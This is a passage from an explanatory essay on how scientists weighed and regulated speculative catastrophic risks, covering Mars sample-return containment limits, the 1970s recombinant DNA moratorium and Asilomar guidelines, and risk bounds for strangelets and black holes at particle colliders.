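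Neither of the first two landings produced any sign of lunar life, though some plants oddly grew faster in contact with Moon dust during the tests. In 1970 scientists also reported finding a common human bacterium in a camera the Apollo 12 crew had brought back from an old robotic lander. They thought a technician had breathed on the camera before the lander's launch, but the containment laboratory was so leaky that the bacterium may have got in there. When Earth microbes can reach the samples in such a laboratory, it is also harder for scientists to tell whether the samples are safe.

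In January 1970 the committee agreed to recommend ending quarantine for crews, because conditions on the Moon now made it seem unnecessary. The Space Science Board wanted to keep it for Apollo 13, whose landing site was in the highlands and might differ from the lava plains where the first two missions landed. Apollo 13 never landed. Apollo Explorer explains that NASA kept the quarantine for Apollo 14 because the crew would take a deeper core of soil. When that core also showed no organisms, NASA ended the requirement in April 1971. This was a sensible order, because the agencies relaxed the rule only after testing samples from different places and depths.

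### One chance in a million for Mars

Mars is a more plausible home for microbes than the Moon, since it once had plenty of water. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns this duty into guidelines. They require a mission returning from Mars to "break the chain of contact", meaning nothing exposed to the planet may reach Earth unless it is sterile or sealed in. Reviewers must approve the mission before launch, before it leaves Mars and before it commits to entering the Earth's atmosphere.

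The numerical limit dates from 1999, when John Rummel, NASA's planetary protection officer, wrote in a draft requirement that the chance of releasing a single unsterilised particle 0.2 micrometres (0.0002 millimetres) or more across must be below one in a million. He defined the limit by particle because engineers can design a container to hold one and check the design. An airtight seal would have been harder to build and would have relied on sensors that might fail. The size came from the filters that laboratories used to sterilise liquids and air.

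The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) reviewed this limit for the European Space Agency (ESA). By then biologists had found smaller microbes, and the reviewers also wanted to cover viruses and gene transfer agents, virus-like particles that carry genes between microbes. The smallest known virus was 0.017 micrometres across, so the reviewers cut the permitted size to 0.01 micrometres. Particles between 0.01 and 0.05 micrometres might be tolerable if a stricter limit could not be met at reasonable cost and independent experts agreed. Anything larger was unacceptable because it might contain a whole living cell.

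The reviewers kept the probability at one in a million. Rummel had used this figure in his letter because governments and the public already accepted it in other fields, and because it was strict enough to expose the difficulties of design and cost. The figure grew out of a 1973 US government notice that described a risk so small that it is "essentially zero". The US Food and Drug Administration later set that level at a lifetime risk of one in a million. The European Science Foundation admits that it is almost impossible to find a justification for the number. Rummel also co-wrote the foundation's report with 12 others, so the review of his limit was not fully independent.

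A limit that makes sense for one person's risk of cancer need not make sense for the whole planet. The reviewers' answer was that they were not setting an acceptable-risk limit at all. If *r* is the chance that a particle escapes and *h* is the chance that an escaped particle then causes a disaster, the chance of disaster is

*r* × *h*.

The rule limits only *r*. If *h* were 1 and the disaster killed everyone, the expected harm at the limit would again be 8,000 deaths. If *h* were one in a thousand, it would be 8. Most experts believe *h* is far lower than that, but nobody has measured it. The rule is a reasonable instruction to engineers, who can calculate *r* from the design, but whether the mission should fly still depends on a judgement about *h* and on what the samples are worth.

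There are good reasons to think *h* is small. Oxygen would poison many organisms that had evolved without it, and most of the Earth is much warmer and wetter than Mars. A parasite also needs to be adapted to its host. But the biologist Joshua Lederberg pointed out that our immune systems would not be adapted to the parasite either, and called this "a conceptual impasse".

The European Science Foundation also chose a version of the precautionary principle that requires the best available technology, with the numerical limit as a minimum standard. If existing equipment could not meet the limit, engineers would have to develop better equipment. A version that required proof of safety would mean cancelling the mission, since nobody can show that Martian samples pose no appreciable risk.

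### The containment that the limit requires

Before the capsule leaves Mars orbit, the samples must be inside a sealed container whose outside is free of Martian dust. A micrometeoroid might puncture the container on the way home, so the designers need a way to detect damage before re-entry. Once the capsule is coming down, there will be very little time to work out whether a warning is genuine. After landing, people will have to move the container to a laboratory and may make mistakes that the engineering calculation leaves out.

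The European Science Foundation recommends treating the samples as Risk Group 4, the class for pathogens such as Ebola that spread between people and usually have no treatment. Staff would handle the samples in a laboratory of the highest biosafety level until tests showed they were harmless. The same building must also protect the samples from Earth microbes, which scientists might mistake for Martian life. These two aims conflict, as they did in Houston, because low pressure keeps organisms in but draws outside air towards the samples.

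A robotic mission avoids Apollo's worst conflict because it has no crew to rescue. The National Research Council concluded from Apollo that the laboratory should be as simple as possible, and that its staff would take the rules seriously only if the plan had no obvious holes. It also concluded that the project's managers should not be able to overrule planetary protection for convenience. The Council thought two years had been too little time to hire and train the lunar laboratory's staff.

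### Rocks that arrive by themselves

Some people object that these precautions are unnecessary because Martian rocks already land on Earth. Asteroid impacts throw them off Mars, and by 2012 scientists had studied more than 50 Martian meteorites. They argue that if this material has been arriving for billions of years without wiping out life, a few more grams should make no difference. Physicists use a similar argument, based on cosmic rays, to defend the safety of particle colliders.

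The argument depends on how well microbes survive the journey. A meteorite goes through a violent launch, usually a very long exposure to radiation in space, and a hot passage through the atmosphere. A spacecraft would bring its samples back much faster and shield them on the way. If the natural journey kills everything, we can learn nothing from the meteorites about a living organism in a sealed tube. The argument is much stronger if some microbes do survive, because they have already reached the Earth.

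The evidence from meteorites covers only organisms that can survive the trip between planets. The European Science Foundation accepts that live microbes may occasionally have made that trip, but says that recent contact must have been very limited and that any past exchange might have affected evolution on Earth. Life's survival is therefore weak evidence that no arrival ever did serious damage. The meteorites are a reason to lower one's estimate of *h*, perhaps by a lot, but they do not remove the need for containment.

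### Plans in 2026

NASA's Perseverance rover has collected samples on Mars, but the joint American and European plan to fetch them has stalled. *Planning Considerations Related to Contamination Control for the Return and Analysis* (2025) still called the campaign "proposed" and noted that nobody had set rules for keeping the samples clean after they reach Earth. In January 2026 the US Congress declined to support NASA's existing programme. China plans to launch its own mission, Tianwen-3, in about 2028. The Outer Space Treaty binds all the countries involved but contains no numerical limit.

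Work on safety has continued without a firm date for returning the samples. ESA's current standard sets the probability limit at one in a million for particles of 0.01 micrometres or more, over the first 100 years after launch from Mars. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reports that a new review upheld this limit. The reviewers thought Perseverance's samples less risky than material from deep underground, because radiation reaches the shallow rock that the rover can drill, but they found no grounds for relaxing the rules. They described one in a million as "a practical convention" and suggested that people may accept less risk after the recent pandemics. They want the limit reconsidered at once if anyone confirms signs of life on Mars before the samples leave. In June 2026, *Mars Sample Return Campaign* (Cowing, 2026) announced that a team assembled by NASA and ESA had proposed a protocol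 for testing whether the samples are safe.

Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a more ambitious proposal, by an invasive-species biologist and a former Pentagon strategist, to put the first containment laboratory on the Moon. This would keep unknown organisms away from Earth until scientists had tested them. The laboratory would be expensive, and any people who worked there would eventually have to come home. If one of them fell ill, officials would have to choose between the patient and the quarantine, as Apollo's planners did when they favoured the patient.

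## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Biologists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of DNA from different organisms and joining them. They then put the joined DNA into a living cell, usually a bacterium, which copies the DNA each time it divides. They most often use *Escherichia coli*, other strains of which live in the human gut. In the early 1970s some biologists worried that *E. coli* carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect a laboratory worker, pass the genes to other gut bacteria and spread cancer outside the laboratory.

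Concern about recombinant DNA began with a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1971 (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, was there to learn how to handle animal cells. She told the class that she planned to copy the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals, inside *E. coli*. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that he stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but that winter he consulted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and suspended the work.

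By then another member of Berg's group had joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but nobody put the product into a living cell. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join DNA and used it to make the same kind of hybrid, which she then destroyed in a steam steriliser. (The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that Berg had not planned to put his hybrids into bacteria, but this was the whole point of Mertz's project.)

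Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccines, and Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, notes that millions of people received it in the 1950s with no sign of harm. But when Berg had his laboratory staff tested in 1973, all of them had antibodies to the virus. If his laboratory could not keep SV40 away from its own workers, it could hardly promise to contain a bacterium carrying the virus's genes.

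In January 1973 Berg held a small meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be few compared with the lives that cancer research would save. Berg compared doing nothing to playing Russian roulette with scientists' own health and that of the people who relied on their judgement. Black's argument holds if no more than ten people die, but Pollack feared something that multiplies, so nobody could say how many deaths there would be.

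### The moratorium of 1974

Mertz's easier method soon spread. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used it to join two sets of antibiotic-resistance genes and copy them in *E. coli*. Boyer described the result at a conference in June. Some listeners were alarmed, and the biochemist Maxine Singer and her conference co-chair wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee. Its members now knew that Cohen, Boyer and a student of Berg's had also copied frog DNA in bacteria, so the method would probably work with genes from any species.

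In July 1974 the committee published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to have the hazards tested and to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The 11 signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

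Nobody could enforce this moratorium, and many scientists disliked it. Yet everyone observed it, according to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995). Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest precedent in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The 1974 request was easier to keep because only a handful of laboratories could do the work, the letter did not restrict many other experiments, and the request was due to be reconsidered soon.

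### Barriers to match the risk

About 150 people met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes them as mostly American scientists, with some representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), Alex Capron, one of the few lawyers there, recalls that scientists queued at the payphone during breaks to tell colleagues about the latest advances. The lawyers warned the scientists that if they did not regulate themselves, less sympathetic outsiders would.

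Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, who could calculate whether the atmosphere would ignite, the biologists at Asilomar had no theory for predicting what a bacterium with foreign genes would do. The obvious way to find out was to make one. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes a participant, Philippe Kourilsky, who asked how anyone could learn the real hazard "without taking a minimum of risk".

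The organisers proposed letting most of the work go ahead behind barriers, with stronger barriers where the estimated risk was higher. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and therefore recommended that the rules start strict and change as evidence came in. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or with genes for toxins. Some prominent participants objected to any restrictions.

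The most useful idea at the meeting was biological containment, which means working with bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. Gloves can tear, as NASA had discovered with its Moon dust, but a bacterium that needs nutrients found only in the laboratory will die even if it escapes. Berg and colleagues expected such strains to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", but insisted that researchers test the strains before relying on them.

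### An example from the guidelines

In the summer of 1976, NIH issued guidelines that assigned each permitted experiment with *E. coli* a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. P1 was ordinary good laboratory practice. P2 added precautions against airborne droplets, P3 required lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain, K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 bacteria met the EK2 standard and had also passed tests in animals.

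Suppose a researcher wants to study a chicken gene. The simplest method is to break up all the bird's DNA and put the fragments into bacteria at random, a "shotgun" experiment. Some fragments might contain a dormant virus, so the guidelines require P3 and EK2. If the researcher first purifies the gene to 99 per cent and shows that no harmful genes are present, one of the two levels may drop by a step. Once the researcher has isolated a colony of bacteria carrying the gene and shown that it is harmless, P2 and EK1 are enough. The DNA of animal viruses starts at a higher level:

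| Foreign DNA put into *E. coli* | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Bird, random fragments | P3 and EK2 |
| Bird, purified and free of harmful genes | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Bird, isolated colony shown to be harmless | P2 and EK1 |
| Animal virus | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal virus, copied and shown to be free of harmful genes | P3 and EK2 |

Mertz's experiment belongs in the fourth row. In January 1977 nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so she would have needed one of the few P4 laboratories.

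The biological level adds a great deal of protection. Singer expected a typical laboratory accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 bacteria of an EK2 strain escape, the expected number of survivors is

1,000 × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 0.00001,

or about a one-in-100,000 chance that even one survives. A dense ten-litre culture holds roughly ten trillion bacteria, of which 100,000 might survive if all of it leaked. This helps to explain why the guidelines generally limited work on harmful products to smaller volumes.

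Like the one-in-a-million rule for Mars, these figures concern only escape. Nobody could estimate the chance that an escaped organism would do harm. The guidelines treated primate DNA as more dangerous than bird DNA, and bird DNA as more dangerous than DNA from frogs or plants, because primate tissue is more likely to contain viruses that infect people and primate genes are more likely to work in the human body. The ranking was a sensible guess about which experiments were worse, but it was not evidence that any of them was dangerous.

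### How advice became a rule

Asilomar's recommendations were only advice, but NIH funded most American research on recombinant DNA. Anyone applying for an NIH grant now had to estimate the hazards, state the containment level and certify that suitable facilities existed. The scientists reviewing each application checked these claims, and NIH could refuse funding. By January 1977 four other federal bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, had said they would apply the same rules to their grants.

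Private companies were exempt from the NIH rules. Congress considered bills to cover them but passed none, though many companies voluntarily submitted their plans to NIH. Researchers with NIH grants did not always comply. According to Yi, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules in the race to copy the insulin gene. NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it was policing research that it existed to promote.

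Much of the daily work fell to local biosafety committees, which every institution doing the research had to set up. They inspected laboratories, certified that equipment met the required level and advised on training. Later versions of the guidelines also made the committees responsible for approving experiments and required them to include some members from outside the institution. The arrangement is inexpensive, and the members know the building and the people. But the outside members are important because most of the committee is reviewing the work of colleagues.

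NIH made the first major revision to its rules in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. By this time, scientists had evidence about the original worry. NIH scientists had put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Biologists also learned that genes move between species in nature, so the new combinations were less unusual than they had seemed. Berg and Singer report that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

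Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) write in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that every institution with NIH funding must still comply with the guidelines, which NIH has relaxed in some areas and extended in others, for instance to synthetic DNA.

### The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a public hearing on 23 June, the day NIH announced its guidelines. The city council then asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work in the city, and later extended the halt. The council appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did this kind of research.

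The board heard evidence from both sides for several months. In January 1977 it concluded that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards, and the council made these conditions law in February. The National Library of Medicine is therefore wrong to say that none of the federal, state or local controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

The Cambridge residents came to nearly the same conclusion as the experts, although many scientists had feared that public debate would end in a ban. Their review delayed the riskier experiments by roughly half a year. One city is a small sample, and the board could start from rules that specialists had already written. Still, the case shows that people without a stake in the research could understand the evidence and reach a reasonable decision.

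### Does a harmless outcome vindicate the caution?

Berg's view of the moratorium changed. In March 1977, in the middle of the political fight, he told a television interviewer that speaking out had been right at the time. He added that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it again, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. By 1995 he and Singer accepted that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were correct. AI Impacts quotes him in 2007 as saying that the organisers had overestimated the risks but "had no data as a basis for deciding", and that prudence was therefore sensible. In 2015 he recalled that the committee members had thought there was probably little or no risk, but that nobody could say it was zero.

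This defence is hard to test because either outcome would have seemed to support it. Nobody fell ill, and Berg says that he was right to be careful, but if someone had, people would have said that he was right to worry. Since the outcome can't settle the question, we have to judge whether the pause was reasonable given its drawbacks and what the committee knew in 1974.

Suppose that drugs and vaccines made with recombinant DNA would save 10,000 lives a year, and that the moratorium delayed all of them by its full seven months. About 5,800 people would then have died because of the delay. If the feared disaster was an epidemic that would kill a million people, the pause was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of that epidemic by at least one in 170. Scientists who thought there was probably no risk might have estimated a smaller reduction. But the delay surely caused fewer than 5,800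 deaths, since the moratorium stopped only some experiments, and the products took until the 1980s mainly because the biology was harder than expected. If the moratorium delayed the products by one month, it needed to lower the chance of the epidemic by only one in 1,200.

On these invented figures, a short pause looks like a reasonable bet. The committee had identified a specific way in which harm might occur, through a gut bacterium that exchanges genes with its neighbours. That is a much stronger argument than "nobody could say zero risk", which is true of any experiment. The pause yielded little evidence about the hazard, but it gave scientists time to agree on graded rules and on the use of weakened bacteria. The years of strict containment that followed probably burdened research more than the moratorium did, so the defence of the whole policy depends heavily on how quickly NIH loosened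 the rules.

The safety record tells us about the hazard, and here too it has limits. If a large number of similar trials, *n*, produce no harm, we can be 95 per cent confident that the chance of harm in each is below about

3 / *n*.

Berg and Singer counted "literally millions" of experiments without incident by 1995. Three million experiments without incident would put an upper bound of one in a million on the risk per experiment. In 1974, scientists had done too few experiments to give a useful bound. They did many of the early experiments behind barriers, which may have prevented some accidents, but there were still no incidents after the barriers were removed. This record is good evidence that ordinary gene copying is safe, but it doesn't cover the experiments that remained off limits, such as those with the most dangerous pathogens.

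### Scientists as judges of their own work

Critics of Asilomar object more to who wrote the rules than to the rules themselves. Nearly everyone with a say at the conference was a scientist, and many wanted to do the experiments. The NIH committee that drafted the guidelines had 14 members listed in July 1976, and only one, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. Mertz, whose project had started the debate, gave up recombinant DNA research because she thought society should decide whether such discoveries benefited it.

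Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, replies that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm against their own interests. He adds that journalists made up more than a tenth of the participants and were free to report everything. This is a fair point about secrecy, and such openness was a great improvement on the Manhattan Project. But the journalists had no part in making the decision.

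The scientists' interests were also more complicated than Berg's reply suggests. Yi points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. Cohen and Boyer, the inventors it named, had both signed the letter calling for the moratorium, and in 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech to exploit the method. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, but he knew of the plan. Some of the people assessing the hazard therefore stood to gain if the work resumed, though this doesn't prove that money influenced the guidelines.

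The Asilomar organisers also left out biological weapons, human genetic engineering and the effects of business on universities. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, partly for lack of time and partly because many applications were still speculative. For gene therapy this seems reasonable, since it was years away and other people could discuss it later. Weapons were a more immediate danger. The treaty banning them came into force a month after the conference, and many scientists thought the matter settled, but the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret programme that used genetic engineering. A discussion at Asilomar probably would not have prevented this, because containment rules protect against accidents and do little to stop a government that wants a dangerous microbe.

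### The return to Asilomar in 2025

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The organisers tried to answer the old criticisms. Clark (2025) reports in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that they invited social scientists, regulators, artists and 60 younger participants, and put biological weapons and artificial intelligence on the programme. In his opening address the historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, said that people remember the original meeting in three competing ways: as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption of science, or an elite's attempt to escape regulation.

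The wider guest list made agreement harder. The 1975 conference had produced a single set of recommendations that NIH could turn into rules, whereas the 2025 summit led to 27 separate statements, called "entreaties", including one on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) explains that a statement needed the endorsement of only 10 per cent of participants. Some participants were frustrated that the meeting had not achieved more, though a Rice biologist called it the first leg of a relay race.

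Several people doubted that the original model could work again. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who took part, told Michigan Public that so few people did this research in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, he thinks the stakes are higher, and he no longer believes that researchers alone should decide. Berg had reached a similar conclusion in 2004 for different reasons. He argued that the 1975 scientists settled a safety question before organised opposition had formed, whereas disputes over embryo research or modified crops involve commercial interests and moral conflicts that a conference of experts cannot resolve.

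Participants at the summit gave examples of both problems. The 1976 guidelines forbade any deliberate release of an engineered organism, but American farmers now use nitrogen-fixing bacteria on millions of acres, and some researchers want microbes that would live in concrete and repair its cracks. Laboratory containment cannot make such products safe, because they are meant to survive outside. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out known viruses that infect people. According to Rice University, a user put the missing data back within a month and released the altered model publicly. NIH could enforce its rules in the 1970s because most people who could do the work needed its funding, but this user did not need a grant.

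## Particle colliders and the chance of destroying the Earth

A particle collider accelerates two beams of particles almost to the speed of light and collides them, which packs a lot of energy into a tiny volume. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, New York, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei at record energies. That July, *Scientific American* printed a reader's letter about the danger of black holes at Brookhaven. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that the machine could not make one, but mentioned another hazard, a particle that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself. He called this disaster "not plausible". Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how the press reported on it anyway.

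Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the possible disasters. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay. In the same month, three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, issued their own assessment. RHIC began operating in 2000. The same fears returned before CERN started up a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), in 2008, and opponents went to court that year.

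### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Wilczek had in mind a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a heavier kind, the strange quark, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and do no harm. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that such a strangelet might eventually turn the Earth into a lump about 100 metres in radius.

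Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower one. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, not only the Earth.

The remaining fear was that a black hole would swallow the Earth from inside. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for Brookhaven, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues calculated that gravity in a collision would have at most 10<sup>-22</sup> of the strength needed to form one. They thought it "a pipe dream" that any foreseeable accelerator would come close. By 2001, however, theorists were discussing whether the LHC might make tiny black holes, because gravity could be far stronger at short distances if space has extra dimensions. No experiment has found such dimensions, but within a year or two of the review, theorists had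 called into question its confident claim about what theory allows.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Similar collisions happen in nature all the time. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that strike the Earth, the Moon, the stars and one another. The most energetic ones collide at energies above 100 trillion electronvolts (TeV), compared with 14 TeV at the LHC. If a huge number of natural collisions have done no harm, a much smaller number in a laboratory should be safe.

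Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument in 1983, for vacuum decay. They estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> collisions like RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe from which a spreading disaster could have reached us by now. RHIC would make about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years, so the risk bound is

2 × 10<sup>11</sup> / 10<sup>47</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>-36</sup>.

This assumes that collisions between iron nuclei, which are common in cosmic rays, are as dangerous as RHIC's. Gold is about 100,000 times rarer than iron, so collisions between two gold nuclei are about 10 billion times rarer. Jaffe and colleagues' bound for gold is still only 2 × 10<sup>-26</sup>.

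The argument is weaker for strangelets because those made in a collider might move much more slowly than those made by cosmic rays. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris keeps moving at nearly the speed of light. Dar and colleagues expected a strangelet moving that fast to break up in its first collision with another nucleus. The Moon might therefore have survived only because cosmic rays never produced a slow strangelet there.

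Jaffe and colleagues allowed for this break-up, though not in the extreme form that Dar and colleagues considered. The bound they obtained from the Moon's survival depends on which natural collisions one counts as equivalent to RHIC's:

| Natural collisions counted | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
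| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no limit) |

They took the first row very seriously because theory suggests that strangelets form more easily at lower energies and that iron nuclei are heavy enough to make them. But the last row, which is closest to what RHIC does, provides no reassurance.

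Dar and colleagues looked instead for natural head-on collisions, in which two cosmic rays meet in space. The slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the gas between the stars and end up inside new stars. If *p* is the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet, a typical star would contain about 10<sup>16</sup> *p* of them. A galaxy has about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> stars and is about 10<sup>10</sup> years old, so the number of stars destroyed each year would be about

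2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> *p* / 10<sup>10</sup> = 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> *p*.

Each of these deaths would look like a supernova, an exploding star. Astronomers count fewer than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause at most half that many without anyone noticing, so *p* must be below 10<sup>-19</sup>. RHIC would make 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, so the bound is 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year.

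This argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that a strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start absorbing the Earth, but decay long before it became part of a star. They considered such a particle highly contrived. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further ways the bounds could fail, though none weakens the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

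Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theoretical arguments. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough and have a negative charge, and a collision would have to produce one. They thought each of these unlikely. A strangelet would be cold and dense, whereas the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. In one model, the chance that RHIC would ever produce a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 × 10<sup>-35</sup>.

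### Black holes at the LHC

Before the LHC started, Giddings and Mangano (2008) made three arguments in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, each on the assumption that the previous one had failed.

The first argument for safety was that any black hole made in a collider would decay. According to a theory of Stephen Hawking's, black holes radiate energy, and tiny ones vanish almost at once. Hawking's original derivation relies on some doubtful assumptions, but physicists have since reached the same result in several other ways. Quantum mechanics also gives a more general reason to expect decay. A heavy object breaks up into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would prevent a black hole formed from quarks from decaying. It should last about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds.

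Even if black holes did not decay, most would form from charged quarks and carry an electric charge, which would slow them as they passed through matter. The Earth would have stopped the lighter ones that cosmic rays made, and the Sun would have stopped much heavier ones. Since the Earth and the Sun still exist, a stable, charged black hole cannot be dangerous. A dangerous one would have to lose its charge without decaying, although the quantum process that would remove its charge is much like the one behind Hawking radiation.

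The last argument applies even if black holes are stable and neutral. Those made by cosmic rays would pass straight through the Earth, but the LHC might make a few that were slow enough to stay. Their growth would depend on the distance below which gravity becomes unusually strong. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to grow to a dangerous size. If it is more, the Earth could be at risk, but black holes made by cosmic rays would also have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser than the Earth, and destroyed them. Such stars last a billion years or more, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 nanometres, including all those that could put the Earth at risk.

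To be cautious, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the stars. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Their paper gives no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10<sup>-40</sup> in a talk at Oxford.

### A hundred and twenty expected deaths

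Adrian Kent, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge, did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to the claim that the empirical bounds were enough to show it was safe. He multiplied Dar and colleagues' bound by the ten years of operation and by the 6 billion people then alive:

2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> × 10 × 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> = 120.

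The bound therefore shows only that the expected number of deaths is no more than 120. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and guessed that most people would set the limit at about ten. Dar and colleagues' bound for a slower destruction of the Earth is a hundred times weaker and allows up to 12,000 expected deaths. The Moon bound of 10<sup>-5</sup> allows up to 60,000.

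Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. But their bound of 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per year allows one expected disaster over that time (500 million × 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> = 1), so it is compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. Its weakest numerical bound was one in 10,000, which it called "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the four physicists removed the phrase, refined their calculation and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again.

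Kent later suggested how the mistake might have arisen. If disaster at RHIC had been almost certain, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and it would almost certainly not have survived. But if the chance of disaster was one in 10,000, the expected number on the Moon was only one, and the Moon had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The Moon's survival is therefore much weaker evidence against a small risk than against a large one. At 95 per cent confidence, the 3/*n* rule for harmless recombinant DNA experiments would make all the Moon bounds about three times weaker.

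Kent's paper also gave the weakest of the Moon bounds he discussed as twice its true value, an error he corrected in 2015. He describes this bound, which allows 60,000 deaths, as the most conservative in the review, but the fourth row of the table is more conservative and sets no limit.

Alvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. This objection is weak, because the same calculation is standard for other hazards. A better objection is that the bound is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Kent agrees, and says the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. The calculated figure of 120 expected deaths is useful only for deciding whether the bound alone would be good enough.

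### Kent's limits

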